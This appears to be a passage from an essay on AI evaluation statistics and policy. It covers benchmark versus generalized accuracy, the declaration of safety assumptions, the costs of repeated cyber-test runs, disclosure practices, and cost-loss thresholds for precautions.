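The most detailed guidance on the interval is in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

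Suppose a model always answers the same 83 out of 100 questions correctly and the other 17 incorrectly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain. ISED gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. Adding questions would narrow that interval, but repeating the test would not.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model treats the chance *p* of a correct answer as

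ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. In tests with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages, at the price of more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

The method also shows whether a score varies more between questions or between repeated tries at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the report, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, their scores differed less between questions, but they were less consistent on each one. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore use more questions for the first kind of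 test and more repetitions for the second.

A single run of a single task cannot separate these sources of variation. Even with plenty of data, generalized accuracy applies only to similar questions, not to a better harness or a real target. The statistical report gives a better interval, while the short form includes a claim that somebody can check later.

### Declaring assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify them to outside experts. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, development would have to stop.

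For a model that already exists, they list three main assumptions: the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. A test task is a good stand-in only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real task. This is a demanding standard, because a model that can't break into a network by one route may still find another.

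Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to do so for AI systems that act on their own. The scheme would be much stricter than current practice, and it depends on experts being able to tell a good justification from a merely plausible one.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators could gain confidence in their forecasts from a good track record, but that no such record exists. If developers attached a dated probability to each testable assumption, such as "no outside team will solve this task with our model within six months", experts could eventually see whose assumptions tend to hold.

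### Can evaluators afford more runs?

Automated hacking tests are usually cheap enough to repeat. AISI's runs on shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50. At the typical $168 per run, ten more runs would cost about $1,700 and 149 would cost about $25,000. Failed runs may cost more, since a model that never succeeds can use up its whole budget, and somebody also has to build the network and read the transcripts. Even so, these sums are small compared with the $1.9 million laboratory trial.

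Evaluators can show what such prices mean for an attacker by reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular proposed this measure, and AISI has described it. If a model succeeded in 2% of attempts at $168 each, a success would cost $8,400 on average, which a criminal group might well be able to afford.

Nobody can repeat an eight-week human trial in a laboratory 149 times. Evaluators can save money by first asking whether any likely result would change the decision. If a developer would add safeguards whatever the result, the trial isn't needed for that decision, though it may still be worth running for what evaluators could learn about other models. If the result could change the decision, the developer can use cheaper tests in the meantime and report the wide interval around their results.

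### Would publishing the details help attackers?

Some details would be harmful to publish. Others could use a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards to do the same, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. But the number of runs, the interval, the probability and the deadline are of little use to an attacker, so most of the short form could be public even when the task is secret.

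McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. It also suggests keeping a large part of each test set private, so that evaluators can compare scores on the public and private parts. A much higher score on the public part would be a sign that the model had trained on it.

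These arrangements work only if the outside body can check what it receives. A statement that an institute "has seen the details" is worth much less than a statement that it has rerun the test.

### Does precaution need a probability?

For the worst harms, the cost-loss model leads to much the same conclusion as the argument that developers should take precautions whenever a catastrophe is possible, without pretending to know the odds. If safeguards cost $10 million and the loss would be $1 trillion, C/L is 0.001%, and it would take about 300,000 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below that. No realistic test could do this, so the developer should protect by default, like the builder who covers the materials every day.

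But which precautions to take usually does depend on the probability. Suppose monitoring a model's users costs 0.5% of L and prevents 60% of the expected loss, while withholding the model costs 5% of L and prevents 95%. Monitoring is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.5/60, or 0.8%. Withholding costs 4.5% of L more than monitoring and prevents a further 35% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 4.5/35, or about 13%. At the 4.2% in the worked case, the developer should monitor users but release the model.

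A more serious problem is that people may disagree about L far more than about *p*, and no number of test runs will settle how much harm a pandemic would do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus and finds unresolved problems at every stage of managing these risks, including the decision about how much risk to accept.

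In the simple version of the model, the road crew's employer pays for both the salt and the accidents. A developer pays for safeguards and delays, but most of the loss from a serious attack would fall on other people. If the developer counts only its own share, say a tenth of L, its threshold rises from 2% to 20%, and it will release models without safeguards that would have been worth their cost to society. Regulators therefore have good reason to set the threshold themselves, or at least to require developers to publish theirs.
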